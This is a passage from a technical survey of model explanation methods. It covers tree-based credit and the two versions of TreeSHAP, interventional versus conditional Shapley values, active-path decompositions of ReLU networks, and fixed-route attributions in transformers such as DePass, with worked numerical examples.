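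Gottlieb and Werman (2022), in *DecisioNet*, built a neural tree mainly to save computation. They divide an existing network into branches. At each split, a small module averages each grid of filter responses and uses a weighted sum of the averages to pick one branch. They assign classes to branches by grouping those that the original network tends to confuse. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the first split separates animals from vehicles, and a later split separates land vehicles from the other vehicles.

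A route with two splits contains only two yes-or-no choices, and they don't determine the output. Every leaf can predict all ten classes, so a truck sent down the animal branch by mistake can still be classified as a truck. This also means that most of the decision happens inside the branches, where the trace records nothing. The meaning of the routes comes from the labels that Gottlieb and Werman supplied. When they trained the model without those labels, it did no better than chance.

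The accuracies in the table below are historical. They show how much accuracy each design lost compared with opaque networks of its time, not what image classifiers can do now.

| Model | How a node routes | Accuracy, against opaque networks of the time | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft tree of Frosst and Hinton | Linear filter on the pixels | 96.76% against 99.21% (digits) | Eight filters, drawn as images |
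| ProtoTree of Nauta and colleagues | Distance from the closest patch to a prototype | 82.2% against 85.8% to 87.5% (birds) | About eight pictures, each present or absent |
| DecisioNet of Gottlieb and Werman, two splits | Threshold on averaged filter responses | 86.8% against 87.0% (CIFAR-10); 75.7% against 80.7% (CIFAR-100) | Two choices between groups of classes |

### Credit for each split

One way to turn a route into attributions is to record the mean prediction for the training cases at each node. The method credits each change in the mean between one node and the next to the feature tested at the first of the two, so only features tested along the route can receive credit. Filom and colleagues attribute this approach to unpublished work by Saabas.

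In this example, a tree for "$x_1$ AND $x_2$" outputs 1 only if both features are 1. It tests $x_1$ first. The four possible inputs are equally likely, and the input is (1, 1).

| Step | Inputs still possible | Mean prediction | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | All four | 0.25 | |
| $x_1 = 1$ | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.25 to $x_1$ |
| $x_2 = 1$ | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 to $x_2$ |

A tree that tests $x_2$ first computes the same function, but it gives 0.25 to $x_2$ and 0.5 to $x_1$. The Shapley value, which averages over both orders, gives each feature 0.375.

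*Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2025) uses a decomposition that shows where the difference comes from. The decomposition splits a prediction into an average, an effect of each feature alone, and an interaction that appears only when both features are present. In the AND example, all four parts happen to be 0.25. Credit by split gives the whole interaction to whichever feature the tree tests last, whereas the Shapley value gives half of it to each.

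Dividing an interaction's credit equally among features can also mislead. *Beyond TreeSHAP* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2024) examines a model of Californian house prices in which latitude received positive credit for one house. Most of that credit came from the interaction between latitude and longitude, so the exact location mattered and latitude alone contributed little.

Credit by split accurately describes how the mean changes along the route, but the forward pass never uses those means. A tree needs only its thresholds and leaf values to produce an output. The route is native to the computation in the sense of Madsen and colleagues, but the credit is not. The credit also fails to predict the effect of changing $x_1$ from 1 to 0, which lowers the output by 1 and matches none of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.375.

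### Two versions of TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP, a pair of algorithms by Lundberg and colleagues, uses the structure of a tree to compute Shapley values without going through every subset of features. For an ensemble, it computes the values for each tree and adds them up. The two algorithms differ in how they handle a test on a missing feature.

Path-dependent TreeSHAP follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that took it. Muschalik and colleagues give the method in a form that amounts to

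$$f(S) = \sum_{\ell} v_\ell \prod_{e:\, i_e \in S} R_e(x) \prod_{e:\, i_e \notin S} w_e$$

where $S$ is the set of features present, $\ell$ runs over the leaves, $e$ runs over the branches on the way to each leaf, $i_e$ is the feature tested there and $w_e$ is the share of training cases. In the AND tree that tests $x_1$ first, suppose only $x_2 = 1$ is present. Half the weight goes to the leaf for $x_1 = 0$, with a value of 0. The other half reaches the $x_2$ test and continues to the leaf with a value of 1. The result is 0.5, and working through all four subsets gives each feature 0.375.

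Interventional TreeSHAP fills in missing features from a background dataset. For each case $z$ in that dataset, it considers every hybrid that takes some feature values from the input $x$ and the rest from $z$, and computes Shapley values for the change in the tree's output from $z$ to $x$. It then averages these values over the background cases. At each node, a hybrid can only go where $x$ or $z$ would go, so the algorithm can skip every branch that neither would take.

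For the AND function at (1, 1), a background case of (0, 0) gives each feature a credit of 0.5 (Laberge and Pequignot work through an equivalent example). The case (0, 1) has the same $x_2$ as the input, so $x_1$ gets the full credit of 1. Likewise, (1, 0) gives the full credit to $x_2$. The case (1, 1) is identical to the input, so neither feature gets any credit. The average over the four cases is again 0.375 for each feature.

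The path-dependent version needs no data beyond the counts at the nodes, so it is very fast. Liu and colleagues timed it against the interventional version on a model with 20 trees, explaining 8,000 cases and using the same 8,000 as background. The path-dependent version took 0.09 seconds, the interventional version took 295 seconds, and their own algorithm, FastPD, took 1.26 seconds. FastPD works out in advance which background cases would reach each leaf if the tree skipped certain tests, so it doesn't go through the background again for every new case.

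The version of TreeSHAP a user gets may depend on the software. Liu and colleagues report that the tree libraries XGBoost and LightGBM use the path-dependent version, while Filom and colleagues report that the SHAP library uses the interventional version by default. Two people could therefore run TreeSHAP on the same model and get different attributions.

### One function, two explanations

The versions agree on the AND function because its two features are independent. When features are correlated, the path-dependent values can depend on the order in which the tree tests them. Liu and colleagues prove this with a function of two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each either low or high. The output is 10 if the features match and −5 otherwise. In the training data, both are low in 20% of cases, both are high in 60%, only $x_1$ is low in 10%, and only $x_2$ is low in 10%.

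The table shows the values for an input with both features low. Two trees compute this function, one testing $x_1$ first and the other $x_2$ first.

| | Path-dependent, $x_1$ tested first | Path-dependent, $x_2$ tested first | Interventional, either tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with neither feature present | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Output with only $x_1$ present | 5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Output with only $x_2$ present | −0.5 | 5 | −0.5 |
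| Output with both present | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Credit to $x_1$ | 4.25 | −1.25 | 1.5 |
| Credit to $x_2$ | −1.25 | 4.25 | 1.5 |

The trees give the same output for every input, yet $x_1$ counts strongly for the output in one and against it in the other.

The reversal comes from the middle rows. In the first tree, if only $x_1$ is present, an input with a low $x_1$ goes left at the root. The training cases at the next node all have a low $x_1$ as well, and two thirds of them also have a low $x_2$, so the estimate is 10 × 2/3 − 5 × 1/3 = 5, which reflects the correlation. If only $x_2$ is present, the algorithm divides the weight at the root by the overall shares of 30% and 70%, and the estimate is 10 × 0.3 − 5 × 0.7 = −0.5. These shares do not account for the fact that a low $x_2$ makes a low $x_1$ much more likely. The order of the tests therefore determines which of the two estimates reflects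 the correlation.

Zhou, Chen and Hu (2022), in *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees*, call this the path dependency issue. To address it, they fit a small model at each node that predicts, from the features present, which way the missing feature would send the case. In the example of Liu and colleagues, using the correlation for both features would give an estimate of 5 in both middle rows, and each feature would get 1.5 whatever the order of the tests. More training data wouldn't help, because the path-dependent credit for $x_1$ in the first tree converges to 4.25.

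Filom and colleagues built two trees for their three-valued function. The usual criteria for choosing a split hardly distinguish them, so training could easily produce either. Yet the most important feature according to path-dependent TreeSHAP differs between the two trees for at least 27% of the data points.

Sizeable discrepancies also appear in real data, though the evidence is less direct. Liu and colleagues trained models on 96 benchmark datasets and estimated the importance of single features and interactions with both FastPD and an older algorithm that uses the same node counts as path-dependent TreeSHAP. The two estimates differed by more than 30% for at least one leading effect in 33 datasets. When the researchers instead ran FastPD with only 100 background cases, differences of that size appeared in 9 datasets. In a model of census incomes, the FastPD estimates showed that being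 of prime working age slightly raised the prediction for husbands but not for wives, while the node-count estimates showed no effect for either.

Liu et al. and Filom et al. regard the dependence on structure as a defect, and they are right when the explanation is meant to be of the function the tree computes. If a bank replaces its tree with another that makes the same decision for every possible applicant, a reason in an applicant's favour shouldn't become a reason against. Sundararajan et al. proposed this requirement as an axiom called implementation invariance.

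If the explanation is about the computation, however, the two trees differ because they apply their tests in a different order. An attribution that is the same for both can't show this difference. On this view, a method can legitimately give the trees different attributions.

That defence works better for credit by split than for path-dependent TreeSHAP. Credit by split follows the route the input took and measures how the mean changes at each step. Path-dependent TreeSHAP includes branches the input never entered and averages over orders the tree never used. If a sign changes because correlations were treated inconsistently, the change gives little information about the steps. Readers can see the steps in the route itself. They can use interventional values to explain the function, and FastPD computes these with much less computation than was needed before.

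### True to the model or true to the data

Interventional values are open to the objection about impossible inputs that Kumar and colleagues describe. The main alternative, conditional Shapley values, averages over matching cases. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose. They call interventional values "true to the model" and conditional values "true to the data".

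A linear model that predicts whether people in a US health survey will die within five years illustrates the difference between conditional and interventional values. The model uses age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. Conditional values still give body mass index some credit, while interventional values give it none. That credit would mislead someone who wanted to change the prediction, but it could help an auditor detect when other features are standing in for a sensitive one that designers left out of a model.

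In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict loan defaults and ranked each applicant's features by their Shapley values. They then set the features to their averages one at a time, starting with the top-ranked. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result is limited evidence for that ranking, because the interventional value of feature $i$ in a linear model is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, where $\beta_i$ is the feature's weight and $\mu_i$ its average. That is exactly how much the model's score falls when the feature moves to its average, which is what the test measured. Real applicants may also be unable to change one feature while keeping all the others fixed.

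Conditional values did better in a third experiment, which used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes and trained a Lasso, a linear model that tends to pick a few features from each correlated group. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values. But the elastic net, another linear model, spreads its weights over correlated genes, so its interventional values reflect the correlations better. At least part of the advantage of conditional values therefore came from compensating for the Lasso's selectiveness.

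Researchers still disagree about whether to prefer interventional or conditional values, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two camps. Janzing and co-workers recommend interventional values for almost every use, because conditional values confuse association with causation. Aas and co-workers prefer conditional values for risk management, because interventional ones test the model at points where no data exist. In Madsen and colleagues' terms, interventional values describe a definite intervention but may fail validity. Conditional values avoid impossible inputs, but they don't predict what happens when someone changes one feature without changing the others.

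*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) rejects the slogan and argues that conditional values are true to both the model and the data. It prefers interventional values in court and conditional values in a hospital, and it shows how to split a conditional value into the feature's direct effect and the part that comes through correlated features. Reporting both parts seems better than choosing between the two totals, since the reader can see how much credit the model gives directly. But this requires estimating how the features depend on each other, which *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes as a difficult modelling task. Any error in that estimate would carry over into the explanation.

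According to Filom and colleagues, path-dependent TreeSHAP was originally an attempt to estimate conditional values, but in general it converges to neither conditional nor interventional values, however large the dataset. If the features are independent, all three kinds of values converge as the dataset grows, and the fast path-dependent algorithm is then a reasonable choice.

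## Active paths through ReLU networks

The output of a ReLU network is exactly the sum of the contributions from its active paths, which can be computed using only numbers from the forward pass. Tree methods, by contrast, assign credit along a route using averages that aren't part of the forward pass. The ReLU decomposition holds for the recorded pattern of gates, which may change with a different input. There are also far too many paths to read, so researchers have tried several ways of picking out the few that matter.

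### From gates to a sum over paths

Each ReLU unit takes a weighted sum of the values below it and adds a constant called a bias. The result, $z$, is the unit's pre-activation. The unit then outputs

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = z \cdot g, \qquad g = 1 \text{ if } z > 0, \quad g = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Once the forward pass has settled every gate $g$, only multiplications and additions remain, so one can expand the brackets. In a network with one hidden layer, let $w_{ki}$ be the weight from input $x_i$ to unit $k$, $b_k$ the unit's bias, $v_k$ its weight in the output and $c$ the output's own bias. Then

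$$y = \sum_k v_k g_k \Big(\sum_i w_{ki} x_i + b_k\Big) + c = \sum_{k,i} x_i\, w_{ki}\, g_k\, v_k + \sum_k b_k\, g_k\, v_k + c$$

Each term in the sum over $k$ and $i$ belongs to one path, from input $i$ through unit $k$ to the output. In a deeper network, each $x_i$ becomes the gated output of a lower unit, and the same expansion applies again. Each bias also starts shorter paths. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (Lim, Jo and colleagues, 2024) writes out the full sum, including these paths. *GLAI* (2025) states the result as a theorem that separates two factors. The first is the product of the weights along the path, which is the same for every input. The second is the input value at the start of the path if the path is active, and zero otherwise.

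### An exact split and a wrong prediction

This network has two inputs, two hidden units and no biases:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = 2h_1 + 3h_2$$

At the input (1, 2), the pre-activations are 3 and −1, so only $h_1$ is on and $y = 6$.

| Path | Input value × weights | Gate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 \to h_1 \to y$ | 1 × 1 × 2 = 2 | On | 2 |
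| $x_2 \to h_1 \to y$ | 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 | On | 4 |
| $x_1 \to h_2 \to y$ | 1 × 1 × 3 = 3 | Off | 0 |
| $x_2 \to h_2 \to y$ | 2 × (−1) × 3 = −6 | Off | 0 |

The path contributions are 2 for $x_1$ and 4 for $x_2$, which add up to the output of 6. But setting $x_2$ to 0 lowers the output by 1, not 4, because it raises the pre-activation of $h_2$ from −1 to 1 and opens its gate. Both hidden units then equal 1, and $y = 5$.

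As $x_2$ falls from 2 to 1, the output falls from 6 to 4, as the path credits imply. Below 1, the prediction fails because $h_2$ turns on, and the output rises to 5 as $x_2$ reaches 0. Setting $x_1$ to 0 instead leaves $h_2$ off, and the output falls by 2, as predicted. The credit of 4 for $x_2$ would also be correct if the gate of $h_2$ were held shut during the change. Masking part of a photograph can switch gates in the same way.

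The pre-activations show how far the split can be trusted. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh et al., 2021) uses a formula from earlier work for the distance an input can move in any direction before some gate switches. This distance is the smallest value of $|z| / \lVert \nabla_x z \rVert$ over all the units, where $\nabla_x z$ is the gradient of the unit's pre-activation with respect to the input. In the example, the value is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, for $h_2$ and about 2.12 for $h_1$. The split therefore predicts the effect of any change shorter than 0.71. Setting $x_2$ to 0 moves the input by 2, which is outside that range. The distance can't be calculated from a log that holds only the on/off pattern, because the formula needs the pre-activations. In a large network, at least one unit is likely to be close to its threshold,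 so the safe distance may be tiny.

Adding up the contributions of all the active paths that start at one input gives the gradient for that input times its value. Lim and colleagues point out that gradient times input is therefore the same attribution as the one from the full set of active units. The complete path record thus cannot score higher than gradient times input, a post hoc method, on any test of how faithful input attributions are. The record does add which hidden units each input's contribution passed through.

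Methods that run the model on changed inputs give different results from both. At (1, 2) with a zero baseline, occlusion gives 2 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$, and the Shapley values are 3.5 and 2.5. Both methods rank $x_1$ first, whereas the paths rank $x_2$ first.

An input can receive no credit when the whole output comes from biases. Sundararajan and colleagues give the flat-gradient example $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. At $x = 2$, the only gate is off, so the output comes entirely from the output bias. This account is exact, but like the gradient, it does not capture the effect of $x$.

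### Keeping the paths that favour an answer

Lim and colleagues choose paths by working back from the output. At each layer, they keep up to a fixed number of the units that most raise the target class's score relative to the other classes. Every unit they keep was active in the forward pass, so the paths are recorded, but they select among them with a later calculation.

In one example from Lim and colleagues, a small network outputs 3, and a positive output means the positive class. One active path contributes 3, another contributes −1, and the later biases add 1. Lim and colleagues explain the classification by the first path alone because, they argue, including the second would make the explanation inconsistent. The result is easier to read, but it leaves out the −1 from the forward pass, which a reader would need to judge how close the decision was.

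They also tested the method on VGG-16, an older convolutional image network, adapted to ten classes. The insertion test adds pixels in order of their attribution and gives higher scores when the network's performance rises faster. The selected paths scored 0.936, against 0.883 for gradient times input, which is the exact sum over all paths. In the deletion test, where lower is better, the selected paths scored 0.179 against 0.215, though one variant of integrated gradients did better at 0.168. Selected paths also helped explain why the network had misclassified a photograph of a mantis as a prison. The paths for "prison" highlighted a background that resembled bars.

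### Searching for a smaller network with the same answer

Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, looked for a small part of the network that could give the same answer alone. Their method, distillation-guided routing, multiplies each channel (one filter's grid of responses) by a control value $\lambda$. For a single image $x$, it then searches for the controls $\Lambda$ that minimise

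$$L\big(f(x), f(x; \Lambda)\big) + \gamma \sum_k |\lambda_k|, \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0$$

The first term penalises any change in the predicted probabilities, and the second pushes the controls towards zero. All controls start at 1. After 30 steps, the method returns the best set of controls that left the top prediction unchanged, and the channels with controls above zero form the "critical" path.

This path is a reconstruction, since the original forward pass had no such controls. The search can also set them above 1, which amplifies a channel beyond its recorded value.

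On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, the method kept only 13.51% of the channels in VGG-16. The correct class was among the top five answers for 88.54% of images, compared with 89.99% for the full network. Two simpler pruning methods had to keep about 89% of the channels. Wang and colleagues then switched off the most critical 1% of the selected channels in the original network, or 0.13% of all channels. Accuracy fell by 33.84 percentage points, which is good evidence that the network needed those channels.

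### Why the same output isn't enough

Khakzar and colleagues objected that a smaller network can produce the same output by different means. Removing one unit changes the inputs to the next layer and can turn on a unit that was off. For example, take a network with the input $x = 1$ and these units:

$$a_1 = a_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \quad b_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_1), \quad b_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 - a_2), \quad y = b_1 + b_2$$

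In the full network, $b_1 = 1$, $b_2 = 0$ and $y = 1$. Removing $a_2$ and $b_1$ raises $b_2$ to 1 and leaves $y$ at 1. The remaining path runs through $b_2$, which contributed nothing to the original output.

To show that this can happen in a real network, they built a pruning algorithm that deliberately looks for irrelevant pathways. It scores each unit by the absolute value of its activation times its gradient, which approximates the effect of removing the unit. It then removes the units with the lowest scores above zero, recalculates the scores and repeats. An ordinary pruning algorithm would first remove the units that score zero, since removing them seems to have no effect. This one keeps them, so units that were off remain in the network, and some turn on as others are removed. They ran it on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Of the 10% of units that it ranked highest, about 69%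 had been off in the original forward pass.

Distillation-guided routing did much better when its controls started at 1, as in the original work, with about 8% of the units it selected having originally been inactive. With random starting values, its pathways matched the originally active units much less closely. Khakzar and colleagues think the starting value of 1 explains why Wang and colleagues found meaningful pathways. Khakzar and colleagues' result is therefore stronger evidence against the criterion that a small subnetwork with the same output must contain the information that mattered than against the particular paths found in 2018.

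They also generated images that maximised the network's response through a given pathway. For a photograph of figs, most pruned pathways produced noise-like images. The pathways they chose by each unit's contribution produced images of figs, even with 98% of the units left out.

They measure this contribution either with the same activation-times-gradient score, which is quicker, or by applying integrated gradients to the unit, raising its activation from zero to its recorded value. Both methods give zero to a unit that was off. To get a map of the input, they take the gradient through the selected units while holding every unselected unit at its recorded value. Holding those units fixed instead of removing them keeps all the gates as they were. In tests that removed pixels, these maps beat maps from the same two formulas applied directly to pixels. In a stricter test, which retrained the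 network on the altered images, the maps did about as well as Grad-CAM.

The pathways contain only units that were on, so they are recorded in the same sense as those of Lim and colleagues. The defence of these pathways depends on assuming that a unit that is off contributes nothing. Such a unit adds nothing to the current output, but it can affect how the output changes when the input does. In the worked network, $h_2$ is off at (1, 2) and would get no credit, yet it is the reason that removing $x_2$ lowers the output by 1 instead of 4.

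### Partly open gates

Units near their threshold can have a small effect on an explanation if their gates are partly open. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, keep the forward pass unchanged but replace each hard gate with $\Phi(z/\tau)$ when they trace the output back to the input. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and $\tau$ sets how gradually it rises. An earlier version of the work used a similar curve and called the result an excitation pullback. If $z$ follows a normal distribution under small changes to the input, $\Phi(z/\tau)$ is roughly the probability that the gate would be on for a nearby input.

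With their setting of $\tau = 0.6$, the gate of $h_2$ in the worked network opens to about 0.05. Multiplying the softened gradient by the input gives $x_1$ a credit of 2.14 and $x_2$ a credit of 3.71. These sum to 5.86, so the split is no longer exact. The credit of $x_2$ has moved toward 1 but is still far from it.

On photographs, the soft version predicted changes in the network's score much better. One measure, infidelity, is the squared error between the change in score that the attribution map predicts when patches of an image are replaced and the actual change, after rescaling the map for the best fit. On ResNet-50, average infidelity was 83.3 for the plain gradient, 66.8 for integrated gradients and 6.0 for the soft version. Across three networks, five measures and four pairs of methods, softened or otherwise modified gradients did better in 46 of 60 comparisons and worse in 7, and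 the other 7 were inconclusive. For the one transformer among the networks, the gain came from holding attention and other internal factors fixed.

The plain gradient is exact for the recorded gates, yet the soft version has lower infidelity on ResNet-50. This is strong evidence that in real networks, too, an exact attribution can predict less accurately than an inexact one. The explanation gap of Mehrpanah and colleagues counts any departure from the plain gradient as an error, so by that measure the soft version would be less faithful.

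Satkiewicz and colleagues reconstructed the soft paths from recorded pre-activations, since no gate was partly open in the forward pass. They also used these paths to alter photographs in small steps towards a chosen class. For "ostrich", necks, eyes and beaks appeared in pictures without ostriches. But on ResNet-50 the maps for different classes had an average correlation of 0.21, compared with 0.002 for the version that used gradients. The researchers suggest that this is because classes share visual features, but it could also mean that the maps are less specific to the class. They tested only image classifiers, and their idea that training fixes the strongest paths early remains a hypothesis.

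### Backward attribution as a game

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes the active paths as the result of a game between two players. It builds on a proof by Gaubert and Vlassopoulos that the output of a ReLU network is the value of such a game. A counter starts at the output and moves towards the inputs. At each hidden unit, the player whose turn it is can stop for a payoff of zero or continue. If the player continues, the counter moves to a random unit or input one layer down, with probabilities proportional to the sizes of the weights. A negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. If the counter reaches an input, the payoff is the value of that input, multiplied at each step by the total size of the weights at that step.

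In the worked network at (1, 2), a player who continues at $h_2$ has an equal chance of gaining 1 from $x_1$ and losing 2 through $x_2$, where the negative weight means the opponent receives the payoff. The average payoff of −0.5, multiplied by the total weight of 2, is −1, so the player stops. The same calculation at $h_1$ gives 3, so the player continues. Best play therefore matches the gates. The counter moves from the output to $h_1$ with probability 2/5 and to $h_2$ with probability 3/5, so the value of the game is 5 × (2/5 × 3 + 3/5 × 0) = 6, which equals the network's output.

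The game also yields the gradient. The counter reaches $x_1$ with probability 2/5 × 1/2 = 1/5, and the multipliers on the way are 5 and 2, so the weighted frequency is 1/5 × 5 × 2 = 2, which is the gradient for $x_1$. A second game reproduces layer-wise relevance propagation, a family of post hoc rules that pass credit back from the output one layer at a time. The gates are recorded, but the players and probabilities are a mathematical reconstruction. *Playing the Network Backward* acknowledges that the architecture doesn't single out one game and that other games may give different insights.

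Researchers can compare two networks by their paths as well as by their maps. The distance between two sets of path probabilities is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they share no path. When the researchers randomized a vision transformer's weights layer by layer, this distance rose sharply at the first layer. But the map from the second game still had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the original after they had randomized every layer, so similar maps can come from very different computations. This test is only modest evidence for the distance measure, because the path probabilities depend partly on the weights and new weights will almost certainly change them.

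Changing the game's rules produces new attribution methods. One variant, which makes the players favour the strongest routes, among other changes, scored 0.711 for placing attribution inside the object's outline, compared with 0.644 for the best existing method. But existing propagation rules were better at finding pixels that affected the output. The outline score measures agreement with a human standard, and the network may also have used the background.

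### Cluster paths

*Cluster Paths* (Kroeger and Bindschaedler, 2025) summarises each layer with a single number instead of tracking individual units. The method runs the training images through a trained network and sorts each layer's activations into a few clusters. A new image then gets the number of the nearest cluster at each chosen layer, which produces a path such as 2 → 5 → 1. This path is a reconstruction, although it resembles a route through a tree, because the recorded activations are grouped by a separate procedure after training and the network never uses the clusters.

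Even so, the summary can show what a network has learned. Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained a classifier on pictures of cats and dogs in which most cats had a red patch and most dogs a blue one. Its accuracy fell from 96.5% to 54% when they randomized the patch colours. Of the 4,578 images in one cluster path, 4,576 had a blue patch, and almost all the images in another had a red one. Four post hoc saliency methods also highlighted the patches, so in this case simpler tools could find the same pattern.

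To measure faithfulness, Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained a random forest to predict the network's answer from the cluster path alone. For a network that classifies hair colour, the path predicted 81% of the answers with five clusters in the final layer and about 90% with fifteen. The five final-layer clusters alone predicted 71%. Fine clusters close to the output raise the score because the answer is already nearly settled there. The test also measures only whether the path correlates with the answer on unchanged images. They describe the relationship as a statistical correlation, not a causal guarantee.

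Adding moderate random noise to the images left 90% of the cluster assignments unchanged, and accuracy was 93%. Small rotations, shifts and changes of size together reduced the share of unchanged assignments to about 77%, while accuracy stayed at about 90%. A change in the cluster path is therefore a poor sign that the answer has changed, though it may give early warning that the network is processing an image in an unfamiliar way.

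## Attributions that hold a model's choices fixed

The path sum for a ReLU network is exact because it keeps every gate at its recorded value. Researchers do the same with transformers, the design behind most language models, by also fixing the attention weights, which set how much each token draws on the others. The resulting fixed-route attribution can divide the output exactly among inputs or internal parts, but it gives no credit for the choice of route, even when that choice determined the answer.

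### A router with two experts

An attribution that holds a model's choices fixed can leave out a lot. Suppose a model has one router and two experts. If $x_1$ is above 0, the router sends the input to expert A, which returns $3x_2$. Otherwise, it sends the input to expert B, which returns $-x_2$. At (0.1, 2), expert A runs and the output is 6.

With the route fixed, the model is $3x_2$, so $x_2$ gets a credit of 6 and $x_1$ gets 0. The credit for $x_2$ is correct, since setting $x_2$ to 0 lowers the output by 6. But moving $x_1$ from 0.1 to −0.1 routes the input to expert B, which lowers the output by 8, from 6 to −2, even though $x_1$ got no credit.

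The table compares this with methods that use a baseline of (−0.1, 0), where the output is 0.

| Method | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-route attribution (no baseline) | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Occlusion | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Shapley value | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients, straight path | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The Shapley value averages each input's contribution over both orders of adding the inputs. If $x_1$ is added first, it contributes nothing, because $x_2$ is still 0. If it is added second, it raises the output from −2 to 6, so its average contribution is 4. $x_2$ contributes −2 if added first and 6 if added second, for an average of 2.

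Integrated gradients misses part of the output because the function has a jump, and the completeness guarantee doesn't cover such functions. Halfway along the line, $x_1$ crosses 0 while $x_2$ is 1, and the output jumps from −1 to 3. The gradient for $x_1$ is zero on both sides of the jump, so the integral omits this change of 4, however many points the program samples.

Adding the jump to the credit of $x_1$ would give 4 and 2, the same as the Shapley values, but this match depends on the baseline. With a baseline of (−0.3, 0), the line crosses the boundary later, when $x_2$ is 1.5. The jump is then 6, and adding it gives credits of 6 and 0, while the Shapley values are still 4 and 2.

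Holding a ReLU gate fixed is less of a problem than holding a router's choice fixed, because the unit's value is zero when its gate switches. The output changes slope but doesn't jump, so the error in a fixed-gate prediction grows gradually, whereas the whole error can appear at once when a router switches.

### How a transformer's output splits

A transformer layer has two stages, and each adds its result to the hidden states. In the first stage, attention heads move information between tokens. A head computes a query, a key and a value for each token from its hidden state. It scores how well token $i$'s query matches token $j$'s key, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to 1. The head then adds to token $i$ the vector

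$$z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the hidden state of token $j$ after normalisation, which rescales it to a standard size, and $W$ is a matrix that stays the same for every input. The weights $A_{ij}$ depend on the input. If an analyst treats them and the normalisation factor as constants, $z_i$ is a plain weighted sum, and any split of the hidden states into parts carries over to $z_i$.

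The second stage is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which processes each token separately. Neuron $k$ takes the dot product of $x$ with a stored vector $f_k$, passes the result through a nonlinear function to get its activation $m_k$, and adds $m_k v_k$ to the hidden state, where $v_k$ is another stored vector. The recorded activation determines how much the neuron added in total, but not how to divide that amount among the parts of $x$, because the nonlinear function acted on their sum. Each method therefore needs a rule for dividing it.

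### DePass

*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) carries such a split through the whole model. It starts by assigning each token's hidden state entirely to that token. In every layer, it rescales each part by the recorded normalisation factor, moves the parts between tokens using the recorded attention weights, and divides each neuron's output among the parts. Multiplying each final part by the output vector $W_y$ gives the corresponding input token's credit, and the credits add up to the logit. For "The capital of France is", the logit of "Paris" is about 17.1, of which "capital" gets 8.94 and "France" 5.06.

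For the MLP, DePass uses a softmax. If part $p$ contributes $a_p = f_k \cdot x^{(p)}$ to the neuron's input, its share of the output is

$$\alpha_p = \frac{e^{a_p}}{\sum_{q} e^{a_q}}$$

The shares always add up to 1, but a part that contributes nothing still gets a share. If one part contributes 2 and another contributes 0, the rule gives them 88% and 12%. If 99 other parts contribute 0, the part that contributes 2 gets only 7%.

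The credits also depend on how the analyst groups the input. In one example from Hong and colleagues, the surname "Darrieux" consists of three tokens with credits of 2.00, 2.69 and 1.36, or 6.05 in total. When they treated the surname and the first name as one part each from the start, the surname's credit was 4.12. The logit was the same, so the difference went to other words.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the softmax rule is a heuristic, and they compared it with two alternatives on prompts about facts. They removed the 10% of tokens with the most credit and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. The drop was 81% with the softmax rule, 65% with a rule that rescales the contributions linearly and 59% with one that divides the activation in proportion to them. The softmax rule did best on this test, but the fact that credits add up exactly doesn't show that they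 were split correctly.

The researchers also compared DePass with three gradient methods (gradient times input, integrated gradients and a gradient version of Shapley values) and three methods based on attention weights. The tests used factual prompts and sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", where the model should answer "Alice". On a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, removing the tokens that DePass ranked highest lowered the answer's probability substantially more than removing those ranked highest by the other methods. When the researchers instead kept only the top tokens, all the methods did about equally well, with the attention-based ones slightly ahead.

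Another experiment gave models a false statement before a question. A linear classifier flagged tokens whose hidden states looked untruthful. An earlier method, TACS, removes the flagged tokens. DePass instead traces the untruthful signal back to the input tokens that contributed most to it and removes the same number of tokens as TACS. On one set of factual questions, the false statement cut the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 57.5% to 10.2%. TACS raised it to 25.7% and DePass to 43.1%. Across six models and two datasets, DePass did better in 10 of 12 comparisons.

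Attention heads and neurons can also be ranked by activation size or by activation times gradient. Switching off the heads or neurons that DePass ranked highest reduced accuracy more sharply than switching off those ranked highest by either of these methods. DePass scored the 11,008 neurons in one layer in 7 seconds, while testing each neuron by ablation took 321 seconds.

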